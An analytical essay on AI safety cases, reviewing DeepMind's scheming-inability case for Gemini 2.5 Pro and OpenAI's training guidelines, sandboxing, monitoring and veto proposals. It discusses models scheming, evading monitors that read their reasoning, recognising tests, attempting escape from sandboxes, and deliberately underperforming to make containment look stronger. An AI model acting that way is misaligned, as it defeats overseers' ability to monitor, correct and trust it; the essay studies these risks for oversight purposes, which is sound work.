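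In its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, because that would take both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and the model doesn't have both. The external reviewers looked for defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt a step in the argument, and found one that no test of the model could have revealed, which is that severe harm may not require stealth. For example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

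The Knight Capital loss wasn't severe by the reviewers' definition, which starts at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. But the CrowdStrike update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK, which is enough on its own to challenge the premise. If the premise is wrong, even a perfect measurement of the model's stealth wouldn't establish that the model is safe.

DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and expected its argument to hold anyway in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers also argue that behavioural tests of a black box can't provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment by themselves, and that developers also need evidence about their organisation and working methods. Aviation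 and nuclear power require such evidence alongside product tests. This evidence helps with several assumptions in the table, such as that logs are complete and updates are announced, because those depend on what people at the company do.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, applies the idea before a model is finished. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

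Some of OpenAI's guidelines deal directly with strategic evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run. Such a threshold would limit only the recognition that developers can measure. Under the guidelines, developers should also hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read it, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

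IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports a proposal that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. As with a panel of graders, the veto makes wrong approvals rarer only if the reviewers don't all share the same blind spot.

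OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now trains frontier models without live internet access. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Because this safety argument rests on control, it needs less evidence about what the model would do if nothing stopped it. OpenAI tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, but a model that deliberately underperformed would make the containment look stronger than it is.

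Layers of protection, like a second battery of tests, help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If a monitor misses every escape attempt that defeats the sandbox, it adds no protection against escape.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the September guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is the reliance on listing risks, since a list can leave out the risk that matters. thezvi also wants attempted misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. That would help with the statistics too, because attempts are more common than successes, and an evaluator who counts only successes discards much of her evidence about what the system is trying to do.

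OpenAI has since proposed a common standard for the industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer would therefore have to show that its evidence about a model is trustworthy before relying on that evidence to go further.
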